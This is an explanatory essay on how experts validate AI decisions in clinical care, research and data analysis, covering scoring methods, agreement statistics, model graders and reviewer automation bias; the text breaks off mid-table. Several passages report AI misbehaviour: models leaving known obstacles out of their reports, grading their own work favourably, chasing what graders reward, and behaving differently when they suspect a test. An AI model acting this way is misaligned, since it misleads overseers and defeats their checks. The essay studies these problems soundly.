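Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when given all the facts, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. But according to the same release, every model failed to produce a suitable differential (a list of possible diagnoses) more than 80% of the time. The paper makes the slightly more cautious claim that the failure rate was often above 80%.

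This appears to contradict the emergency study, where o1 did well with very little information. The difference is probably due mainly to scoring. In Brodeur's study, a list earned full marks if it contained the right diagnosis, whatever else was on it. In Rao's, a model got full credit only if it chose every correct option and no incorrect one.

A made-up example shows how harsh this is. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the model would fail about 80% of the questions despite judging 85% of the options correctly. The study's other figures fit this explanation. Average accuracy across all questions was between 81% and 90%, and models scored only about 8 points lower on the differential questions than on the questions about tests.

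The study's headline score also needs some care. Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest, at 78%, but this isn't the share of questions they got right. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on five types of question as the corners of a pentagon, then divided its area by the area of a perfect pentagon. If the accuracies are *a*₁ to *a*₅, this works out as

score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

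A model with 88% accuracy on all five types of question would score 0.88², or 77%. The method is designed to penalise a model that does well on four types and badly on the fifth.

Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors keep several possibilities open, while models settle on one answer too early. The failure rate can't establish this, because a list of possibilities fails whether it is too long or too short. No doctors took the test, and they might have had trouble matching the answer key too. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some models' scores. However, the cases are freely available online, so models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores.

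The study does support a narrower conclusion, that a model that gets the final diagnosis right 90% of the time when it has all the facts can still be much less reliable at the start, when someone has to decide which facts to gather.

### Three times the cost

Most of these tests did not penalise models for long lists. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study, published in NEJM AI, that gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real visits to US clinics and emergency departments and asked for a treatment plan. The researchers priced every test and referral at the rates paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating doctors' plans.

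The 20 general-purpose AI systems averaged $314 per care plan, with individual systems ranging from $209 to $599, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans*. Tests accounted for $176 of the average AI plan and $71 of the average doctor's plan, and most of the remaining gap came from referrals to specialists. Doctors ordered no tests in about two-thirds of the visits. In those visits, the AI systems added tests between 45% and 79% of the time, depending on the system, and often chose the same standard blood tests.

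Instructions to save money helped, but *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи*, Hi-News.ru's Russian account of the study, reports that plans written under the most frugal instructions still cost 1.4 times as much as the doctors'.

These figures are estimates of what the plans would have cost, since nobody carried them out. They also depend on using the doctor's plan as the standard, although doctors can order too little. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans included care that guidelines support and the doctor had left out. The doctor had also met the patient, while the model had only a note. If a doctor skipped a blood test because the patient looked well and had had one last month, those reasons may not have been in the note.

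Other evidence suggests that models can avoid recommending unnecessary care. The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* reports on a study in Annals of Internal Medicine in which models advised against unnecessary tests and treatments in 94.6% of cases, and wrongly advised against necessary ones in only 0.6%. They did worse where medical guidance is disputed. For small thyroid lumps found by chance, for example, they recommended an unnecessary ultrasound in 42.8% of cases. The rate at which chatbots recommended unnecessary tests on identical cases also varied, from below 10% to 80%.

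The two studies may be compatible. Judging whether a particular test is necessary is probably easier than writing a whole plan in which every item is worth having. A model may correctly answer that a scan is pointless for a certain patient when asked, but still include it in a long list of suggestions because nothing in that request prompted it to consider leaving the scan out.

### Thinking of options and leaving them out

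The medical studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they gave the models different information, used different graders, and differed in whether they penalized unnecessary suggestions.

| Test | What the model saw | Who judged the answers | Penalty for unnecessary items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Five written cases, in stages | Researchers who did not know the source | None | GPT-4 43.7%, doctors alone 35.7% |
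| Brodeur and colleagues, management | The same five cases | Two other physicians | Almost none | o1-preview 89% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency | Real records at three stages | Two physicians who did not know the source | None | o1 67% to 82%, doctors 50% to 79% |
| Rao and colleagues | 29 textbook cases, in stages | Medical students with an answer key | No full credit for the question | Differential not fully correct, often over 80% of the time |
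| Cost study | Notes from 200 real visits | Language models that picked out the orders for pricing | The price of the test or referral | AI plans $314, doctors' plans $97 |

Models did best when an extra item carried no penalty and worst when it carried a large one. In the threshold formula from the first section, a scoring system that doesn't penalize false alarms sets their harm to zero, which makes the threshold for acting zero as well. The best strategy is then to order every test that has any chance of helping. A real patient has to pay for those tests, wait for the results and perhaps have a biopsy for something harmless.

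Today's models are therefore very good at coming up with options, often better than doctors, but less good at deciding which ones to drop. This is a serious weakness in open-ended decisions, because choosing a plan mostly means rejecting reasonable alternatives. Developers can probably reduce it by penalizing excessive recommendations when they train and test models. The differences between chatbots in the thyroid and heart tests suggest that some are already much better than others at narrowing the options.

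Counting harm directly avoids some of these scoring problems. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* (2026) describes a test of 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. The best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst made more than 40. Even the best models' error rate would be alarming if patients followed the advice without anyone checking it.

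Models also disagree when there is no single right answer. Researchers writing for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, gave six models four short scenarios from hospital care, five times each, and the models disagreed significantly about what to do. Some disagreement is reasonable, since specialists disagree too, as MYCIN's judges did over penicillin. But a patient who asks one chatbot gets one recommendation and may not learn that another model would have advised something different.

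### A field test in two Nigerian clinics

None of these scores measures whether patients get better. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which follow patients from the time a model gives its advice. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this with a field test at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from a language model and could then revise the plan.

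A doctor at the clinic in Nigeria examined and treated the same patients and judged the plans from before and after the model's comments, without knowing which was which. Patients also had laboratory tests for common conditions, which could show whether a suspected infection was present. This design deals with a problem in the American cost study, where only one side had met the patient.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients after reading the model's comments, and they were very satisfied with its recommendations. The model clearly influenced treatment, but neither fact is evidence that it improved anyone's health. People can be satisfied with a confident, well-written suggestion even when it is wrong.

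Better predictions do not necessarily improve referrals or testing. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, found no study in which AI reduced unnecessary referrals as measured by an independent standard. In one experiment on strep throat, clinicians made better predictions with AI but asked for more confirmatory tests on patients whose result was negative.

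### Research work at Epoch AI

Office work is a different kind of test, because an employer can judge a model's report much as it would an employee's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, judged six recent models this way on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

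Epoch's staff marked the work by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The weaknesses appeared mainly in research tasks, which leave more decisions to the person doing them. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

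These problems resemble those in the medical studies. A researcher with twenty correct results has to decide which two the reader needs to know about, just as a doctor with twenty possible tests has to decide which two to order. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check and improve its report may not fix the problem.

Epoch's test also has limits. Its standard for a good report partly reflects the taste of a small research group whose staff are unusually expert in the subject, and another employer might have accepted work that Epoch rejected. But the result applies to recent models, since Epoch published it in November 2026 and included the leading models of that month.

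OpenAI's own tests from the same month give a different ranking. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps, at about 5% of the cost per task. In Epoch's results, Astra was 17 points behind. OpenAI's comparison is not exact, because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113.

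Part of the explanation may be that many professional benchmarks consist of questions with checkable answers. One that OpenAI cites includes working out from expenditure reports how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Astra answered 62.5% of that benchmark's questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would get about the same result, since 0.91⁵ is about 62%. Astra's accuracy on messy documents is impressive, but it did not have to decide that medical transport spending was the figure worth finding.

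Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, gave a model much more freedom. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would alert equipment sellers to parks and water projects planned by local governments. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan.

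Fable 5.2 came up with 22 ideas of its own, picked one and did a large amount of work to carry it out, which Moxie and Jaakkola would hardly have expected from the systems of 2017. Mollick thinks it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. But whether it picked the best idea depends on how future customers respond, which can't be judged from how polished the plan is.

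### Clean data and a wrong answer

Nesta's *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* shows more precisely where a capable agent can go wrong. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, turned some of its staff's past analyses into tests for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one test, the agent had to combine messy administrative spreadsheets into a single dataset, and it succeeded in every run. In another, it had to build a model that sorts cases into categories, and it beat Nesta's human result every time.

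Nesta then used spreadsheets in which the reporting method changed partway through. Suppose a council publishes the number of households that get help with heating bills. Until 2019 it counts every household that applies, and from 2020 it counts only those whose applications succeed. The figure drops from 10,000 to 6,000, although the council is helping as many households as before. An agent that simply joins the two halves will wrongly show a 40% cut in the number of households helped.

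Nesta told the agent to deal with changes in reporting and methodology as appropriate. No run produced a comparable series, and each returned a wrong dataset that looked clean and was presented confidently. About 20% of runs succeeded when the instructions gave the year the definition changed, and all of them succeeded when the instructions explained exactly how it had changed.

The agent could therefore do the calculation, but it failed to find out what had changed and why. An experienced analyst would do that by reading the notes, noticing a suspicious jump or phoning the department that published the figures. The agent succeeded 20% to 30% of the time on other open-ended problems that needed knowledge of the field or facts from outside the data. Nesta first ran the tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and later on Fable 5, with no visible change in the results, though Fable 5.2 may do better. Nesta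 does not report how many runs it did, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

This is a worse kind of failure than MYCIN's "unrecognized response" because a tidy dataset gives the analyst no reason to look for a problem, and whoever uses the data next may know even less about where it came from. If the agent stopped to ask about the jump, it would take a few minutes of the analyst's time. Nesta concludes that people should choose the methods and let agents build what they specify.

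### When the method is a matter of choice

Some of Nesta's tests had no single correct method. When staff asked the agent to estimate how each answer in a survey affected an outcome, it reported effects for individuals in every run that used the programming language R and effects for the whole population in runs that used Python. Either can be reasonable, but the choice should depend on the research question. Nesta thinks the agent was instead following whichever software packages are most popular in each language.

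In another test, the agent repeated a *difference-in-differences* analysis, which estimates the effect of a policy by comparing the change among people it affected with the change among people it didn't. The method usually assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. The agent's choices moved the main estimate by up to 100%. More worryingly, Nesta's analysts had already concluded that the model's core assumptions did not hold, but no run of the agent reached that conclusion. Some runs raised concerns, but most described the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive.

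Human analysts also make different choices, so independent teams testing the same hypothesis on the same data regularly reach conflicting conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found that AI analysts working independently reproduce this kind of variation, at far lower cost than a study with human teams. An organisation could use this to test how robust a result is. If fifty runs of an agent give similar estimates of a policy's effect, the result does not depend much on the choices that varied between them. If the estimates range from zero to a large benefit, a single confident report would have been misleading.

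But comparing repeated runs will not reveal a mistake that they all share. In Nesta's spreadsheet test, every run with the general instruction was wrong about the change in reporting, so a manager who compared them would not have found a correct series. Somebody had to know that the definition had changed to catch the mistake.

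## How can experts validate a decision that has no single right answer?

Running an agent fifty times shows how stable its answer is, but not whether the answer is good. *Expert validation* tests this by checking a system's decisions against the judgement of qualified people or against later outcomes. This is simple when a laboratory test can confirm the right answer, but harder for the patient with a mass in the lung, because a biopsy and a later scan may both be defensible.

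### Agreement with an expert

The simplest method is to give the same cases to the system and to an expert, and count how often they choose the same option. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who ignored the cases entirely would still agree sometimes. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

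Suppose an expert chooses a biopsy for 60% of lung patients, a later scan for 20% and no follow-up for 20%. The system chooses them for 50%, 30% and 20%. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick the biopsy in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases, the scan in 6% and no follow-up in 4%, so they would agree 40% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 70% of the time, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

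Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one option dominates. The magistrates in Harris County refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of cases. Two magistrates who each refused it to that share of defendants at random would agree 71% of the time, but their kappa would be zero.

This form of kappa counts every disagreement equally, so choosing a scan instead of a biopsy counts the same as sending a cancer patient home. And a high kappa shows only that the system decides as the expert does. A program that copied New York's bail judges perfectly would have a kappa of 1 and repeat all their mistakes.

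### When the experts disagree

Disagreement among experts limits how high any system can score. Suppose that in every case 80% of experts prefer one option and 20% prefer the other. Two experts picked at random will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A system that always chose the majority's option would match a random expert 80% of the time, and no system could do better. It would agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, but would still appear to be wrong in a fifth of cases.

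*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field used a 1-to-5 scale to score 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of colleagues in the other pair only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Overall agreement was no higher afterwards, at 49%. But among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, though these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion.

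The final test kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers match the chosen label on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Chance agreement between two options is 50%, so these figures correspond to a kappa of 0.54 for humans and 0.20 for Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

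This is good evidence that the models available in August 2026 could not stand in for these researchers. It is weaker evidence that the models judge research badly, because they were measured against the opinions of ten people who had about six minutes for each proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that the set-up gave too few resources for a considered opinion. The 77% also comes from the clearest comparisons. Most choices between two good proposals, where help would be most valuable, were excluded because the experts' scores were too close.

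The recorded discussions show why experts disagree. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reading or a literature search would fix those. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment might settle. But in 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment can settle. Anyone validating a system should therefore collect experts' reasons as well as their choices. When a system's choice differs from an expert's, those reasons can help show whether the system may be wrong about a fact or may only need instructions on how to weigh these aims.

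### Comparing decisions without knowing who made them

A *blinded comparison* can show that a system is better than the expert, which an agreement score cannot do because it counts every difference from the expert against the system. In a blinded comparison, experts see several decisions on the same case without knowing who made each one, and say which they prefer or would accept. MYCIN's judges and the doctors who rated o1's diagnoses in Boston worked this way.

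Even when names are hidden, judges may favour whatever they read first, or the longest answer. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared four systems that write research proposals, put the proposals side by side and shuffled their positions separately for each topic and each judge. It also warned the judges in writing about both biases.

No procedure can hide good writing, though, and language models write well. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and propose new research, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that researchers published in that field in 2026. When experts reviewed a selection blind, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who judged by polish would have missed most of the difference. The comparison probably favors the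 human papers somewhat, because ideas that fail when tried are less likely to be published.

Even when judges are perfectly blinded, their preference is still an opinion. If they all learned the same mistaken practice in medical school, they will prefer the plan that follows it.

### Scoring against a written list

Experts can also agree in advance on what a good answer should contain, and have graders check each answer for those items. Two graders are more likely to agree on whether a plan mentions the patient's missed appointments than on whether it is a good plan. The results also show which items an answer missed. Tests such as HealthBench, which Baig and colleagues cite, use experts' lists to grade answers to health questions.

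The trials of management reasoning showed that a scoring list without penalties rewards anyone who suggests everything. Penalties don't fully solve this if graders just add up the points. Suppose each useful step earns one point and a dangerous drug loses three. A plan with ten useful steps and one drug that could kill the patient scores 7, while a safe plan with six useful steps scores 6. Graders have to fail any plan that contains certain mistakes, and the experts need to identify those mistakes before they see any answers.

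Scoring against a list also gives no credit for a good option that none of the list's writers thought of. Although this matters little for a routine prescription, it matters a great deal when the main difficulty is finding the options, because a system that invents a better option will score no higher than one that misses it, and perhaps lower.

### Following what happens afterwards

A *randomised trial* measures results instead of opinions. Researchers randomly assign some patients to doctors who use the system and others to doctors who do not, then compare how the two groups fare. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the system is probably the cause.

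Trials need a lot of patients. If 10% of patients die under ordinary care and an AI system cuts that to 8%, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. By the time researchers have recruited and followed 6,400 people, the developer may have replaced the model. A successful trial shows that a way of deciding works better on average, not that any one decision was right. Someone must also choose which outcome to measure, and a trial that counts only deaths would not show that patients had twice as many painful procedures.

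The outcome that matters often takes too long to appear or is too vague to measure, so researchers measure a substitute, as hospitals did when they used cost. *TastyBench* tested whether models could pick out good research by asking them to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but a fashionable paper can gather citations faster than an important one, and the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

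### How many clean cases are enough?

Whichever method experts use, the number of cases limits what they can conclude. For a success rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. With the 92 pairs in TASTE, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank most of the models. Halving the margin would take about 400 pairs.

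Rare disasters need a different calculation. Suppose experts check *n* decisions and find no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

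upper bound ≈ 3/*n*.

If experts find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. With 250 error-free cases, it could be as high as 1.2%, and lowering that upper bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 such cases. A hospital group that relied on 250 error-free cases and makes 50,000 of these decisions a year could still face 600 serious errors annually. A single serious error among the 250 cases would raise the upper bound from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

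The rule assumes that the checkers recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. They also need to agree on what counts as serious. For an open-ended decision, a reasonable definition of a serious error is a choice that no qualified expert would defend, so the checkers don't have to decide which acceptable option was best. Even this definition can be hard to apply. MYCIN's judges, for example, split four to four over penicillin.

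The biggest assumption is that later cases resemble the ones the experts checked. A record without errors at one hospital does not show that the model is reliable at a hospital with sicker patients, and experts have to start a new count of checked cases for each new version of the model.

### Letting the system pass on hard cases

A system can *abstain*, which means declining to decide a case and passing it to someone else. This works if the system can identify which of its answers are doubtful. A system is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the decisions it makes with 70% confidence will be right.

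In an invented example, a system decides 1,000 cases, and a decision counts as right if a panel of experts accepts it. The system is perfectly calibrated and gives 95% confidence to 400 decisions, 85% to 300, 70% to 200 and 55% to 100. The table shows the results as the system stops deciding the cases it is least confident about.

| Cases passed to a person | Cases the system decides | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
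|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 83% |
| 100 | 900 | 775 | 125 | 86% |
| 300 | 700 | 635 | 65 | 91% |
| 600 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95% |

The system passes the hardest cases to people. It would have been right on 195 of the first 300 it passed on, or 65%, so handing them over improves the overall result only if people are right on more than 65% of those same cases. Their accuracy on ordinary cases isn't enough to tell whether they are.

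Calibration alone is not enough to decide when a system should abstain. A system that gave 83% confidence to each of 1,000 decisions and got 830 right would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that figure to choose which decisions it should abstain from. Confidence also has to be higher for the right decisions than for the wrong ones.

Distribution shift weakens both, because the system learned from past cases how confident to be. Suppose it moves to a new hospital, where its most confident decisions are right only 80% of the time instead of 95%, but it still reports 95% confidence. The 400 decisions it keeps in the last row of the table would now include 80 errors instead of 20, and it would pass none of those errors to a person. Nesta's agent failed in a similar way when it returned a wrong dataset without any sign of doubt.

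The confidence a language model gives, in words or numbers, may depend on factors irrelevant to the case. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability some models assigned to a proposal changed by up to 25 percentage points. A rule that sent every comparison below 70% confidence to an expert might therefore refer the same comparison in one order but not in the other.

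An agent also has to report the problems it runs into. OpenAI wrote in its safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A person who relies on an agent to flag difficult cases will not hear about the problems it leaves out.

### Models as graders

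Expert time is scarce. The ratings and discussions for TASTE took about 90 hours, or roughly an hour for every pair in the final test, going by the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe. Developers therefore often use language models to grade answers, since a model can mark thousands overnight.

A model grader needs validation too. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 70 research proposals and compared their scores with those of a human panel. The standard for the models was how closely individual human reviewers agreed with the panel. This is sensible because it would be unfair to expect a model to agree with the panel more closely than the panel's own members do.

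Graders also have systematic biases. The models in TASTE gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the human researchers, were told not to focus on this. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, though the test covered only 18 pairs. Models also tend to favour their own work. Hong found that Epoch's models preferred their own output to better human work.

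Bias does more damage than random error. Suppose experts prefer a human's report to a model's in 70% of cases, and a grader agrees with the experts 60% of the time, whichever report is better. The grader will pick the human's report in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cases. This understates the human's lead, but with enough cases the grader still identifies the better writer. Now suppose the grader wrote the model's reports, and picks its own in one out of ten cases where it would have picked the human's. The human's share falls to 48.6%, so the model wins, and grading 10,000 cases instead of 100 would only make this wrong result look more certain.

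Using another developer's model as the grader should reduce this bias, though models trained on similar text may favor similar answers. Training may also teach a model to produce answers that graders rate highly. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If developers train and test a model with similar graders, its score may rise partly because it has learned what those graders reward. Experts should therefore mark a random sample of the same answers themselves, including some that the grader rated highly.

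### Models that suspect a test

All these methods depend on a system behaving the same way whether or not someone is checking it. People often behave differently when they are watched, and language models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

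A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's own audit scored how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. It found a link to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

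One small experiment suggests that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in an added line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and the author calls it very tentative.

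In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so part of the gap may come from differences between the cases.

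The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than knowing they were being tested. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect the warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective substantially raised its success rate, and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it.

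This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective. It is also a reason for caution about the medical tests, because a model that treats a written case as an exam might infer that the examiner rewards thoroughness and list more tests than it would for a real patient. The experiments on warnings and shortcuts don't establish that, but researchers could check by presenting the same case once as an exam and once as an ordinary request.

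Test results are still useful. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and Infobae reports that the company uses them to compare models and catch setbacks. But OpenAI warns that these tests can overstate or understate how often a model will misbehave in real use, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even a comparison between two models can mislead if only one detects that it is being tested.

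A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the 3/*n* rule most, because the rule assumes that the checked cases resemble the later ones. Three thousand error-free runs in a test that the model recognises put a bound on its errors in tests, but not in a clinic. A hospital can get better evidence by running the system on real cases as they arrive, recording what it would have done, and leaving the decisions to its doctors. The model then receives the same input it would receive in use, and nothing marks it as a test. This method works for advice but less well for an agent, which has to send the message or place the order before anyone can see what it would do next.

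## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Organisations that use AI in serious decisions often promise that a qualified person will review its output before anyone acts on it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption behind this promise, that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers but the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Reviewers can fail by accepting a machine's advice without enough checking, known as *automation bias*, or by rejecting advice that is better than their own judgement.

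### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Anthropic tested the assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026). Fifty analysts experienced in working out causes from data used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended either extending it to every farm or ending it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices of method that every analyst had to make, each between two defensible options. They could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. They could compare farms by adjusting for existing differences or by using difference-in-differences. They could assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and either count each farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

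The choice of measure can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the programme raises yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs by 3%. Yield per dollar spent then rises by only 1.9%, since 1.05 / 1.03 = 1.019. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网. Yield per hectare therefore supports extending the programme and yield per dollar supports ending it, although both calculations are correct.

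A coin flip secretly determined which option the analyst's agent would favour for each choice. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* explains that the agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. An analyst who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time, whatever their own preferences.

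A coin flip decided which option was recommended, and the analysts agreed with the recommendation 86% of the time. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA. On average, reversing the recommendation changed the share of analysts who chose a particular option by 72 percentage points.

The agent influenced even analysts who had already stated a preference. Mediafax reports that they switched in 60% of cases when the agent opposed their preference, compared with 6% when it agreed. Research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

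Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

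These results show influence but don't establish error. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* fairly points out that someone who follows a convincing and sound argument has not necessarily given up their own judgement. An analyst who accepted every suggestion could have produced a good report, but its conclusion might have depended on a coin flip that no reader could see. If ten research teams used a model with the same preferences, their agreement might also be mistaken for ten independent confirmations.

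### From method to recommendation

The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, the effect was 17 percentage points. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.069), even though, according to TecnoAndroid, the researchers used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

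By that stage, analysts had numerical results to compare with the board's threshold, which probably made them harder to sway. But the agent had already influenced the methods that produced those results. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme using only the agent's four assigned preferences on method. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. So if a reviewer checks only the final recommendation, the important choices may already have been made.

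Using the agent may also have prevented mistakes. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one. The agent users were also faster, taking a median of 65 minutes rather than 90. But the 11 had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so they might have made more errors anyway.

The trial covered one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to make their effect measurable. Ordinary agents may push their preferences less, but they do have them. Nesta found that its agent's choice of method varied with the programming language. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents running the model GLM-5.2 analysed the same evidence about a harmful exposure under different labels, and were less likely to conclude that the exposure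 caused disease when it was labelled "vaccine" than when it was labelled "alcohol" or "X".

### When the advice is wrong

To test whether people catch an AI's errors, researchers need questions with known answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose a model that almost always answered these questions incorrectly. Across five experiments, 3,132 people took part, some with access to the model's advice and some without, and all could decline to answer.

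In the third experiment, with 843 people, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct |
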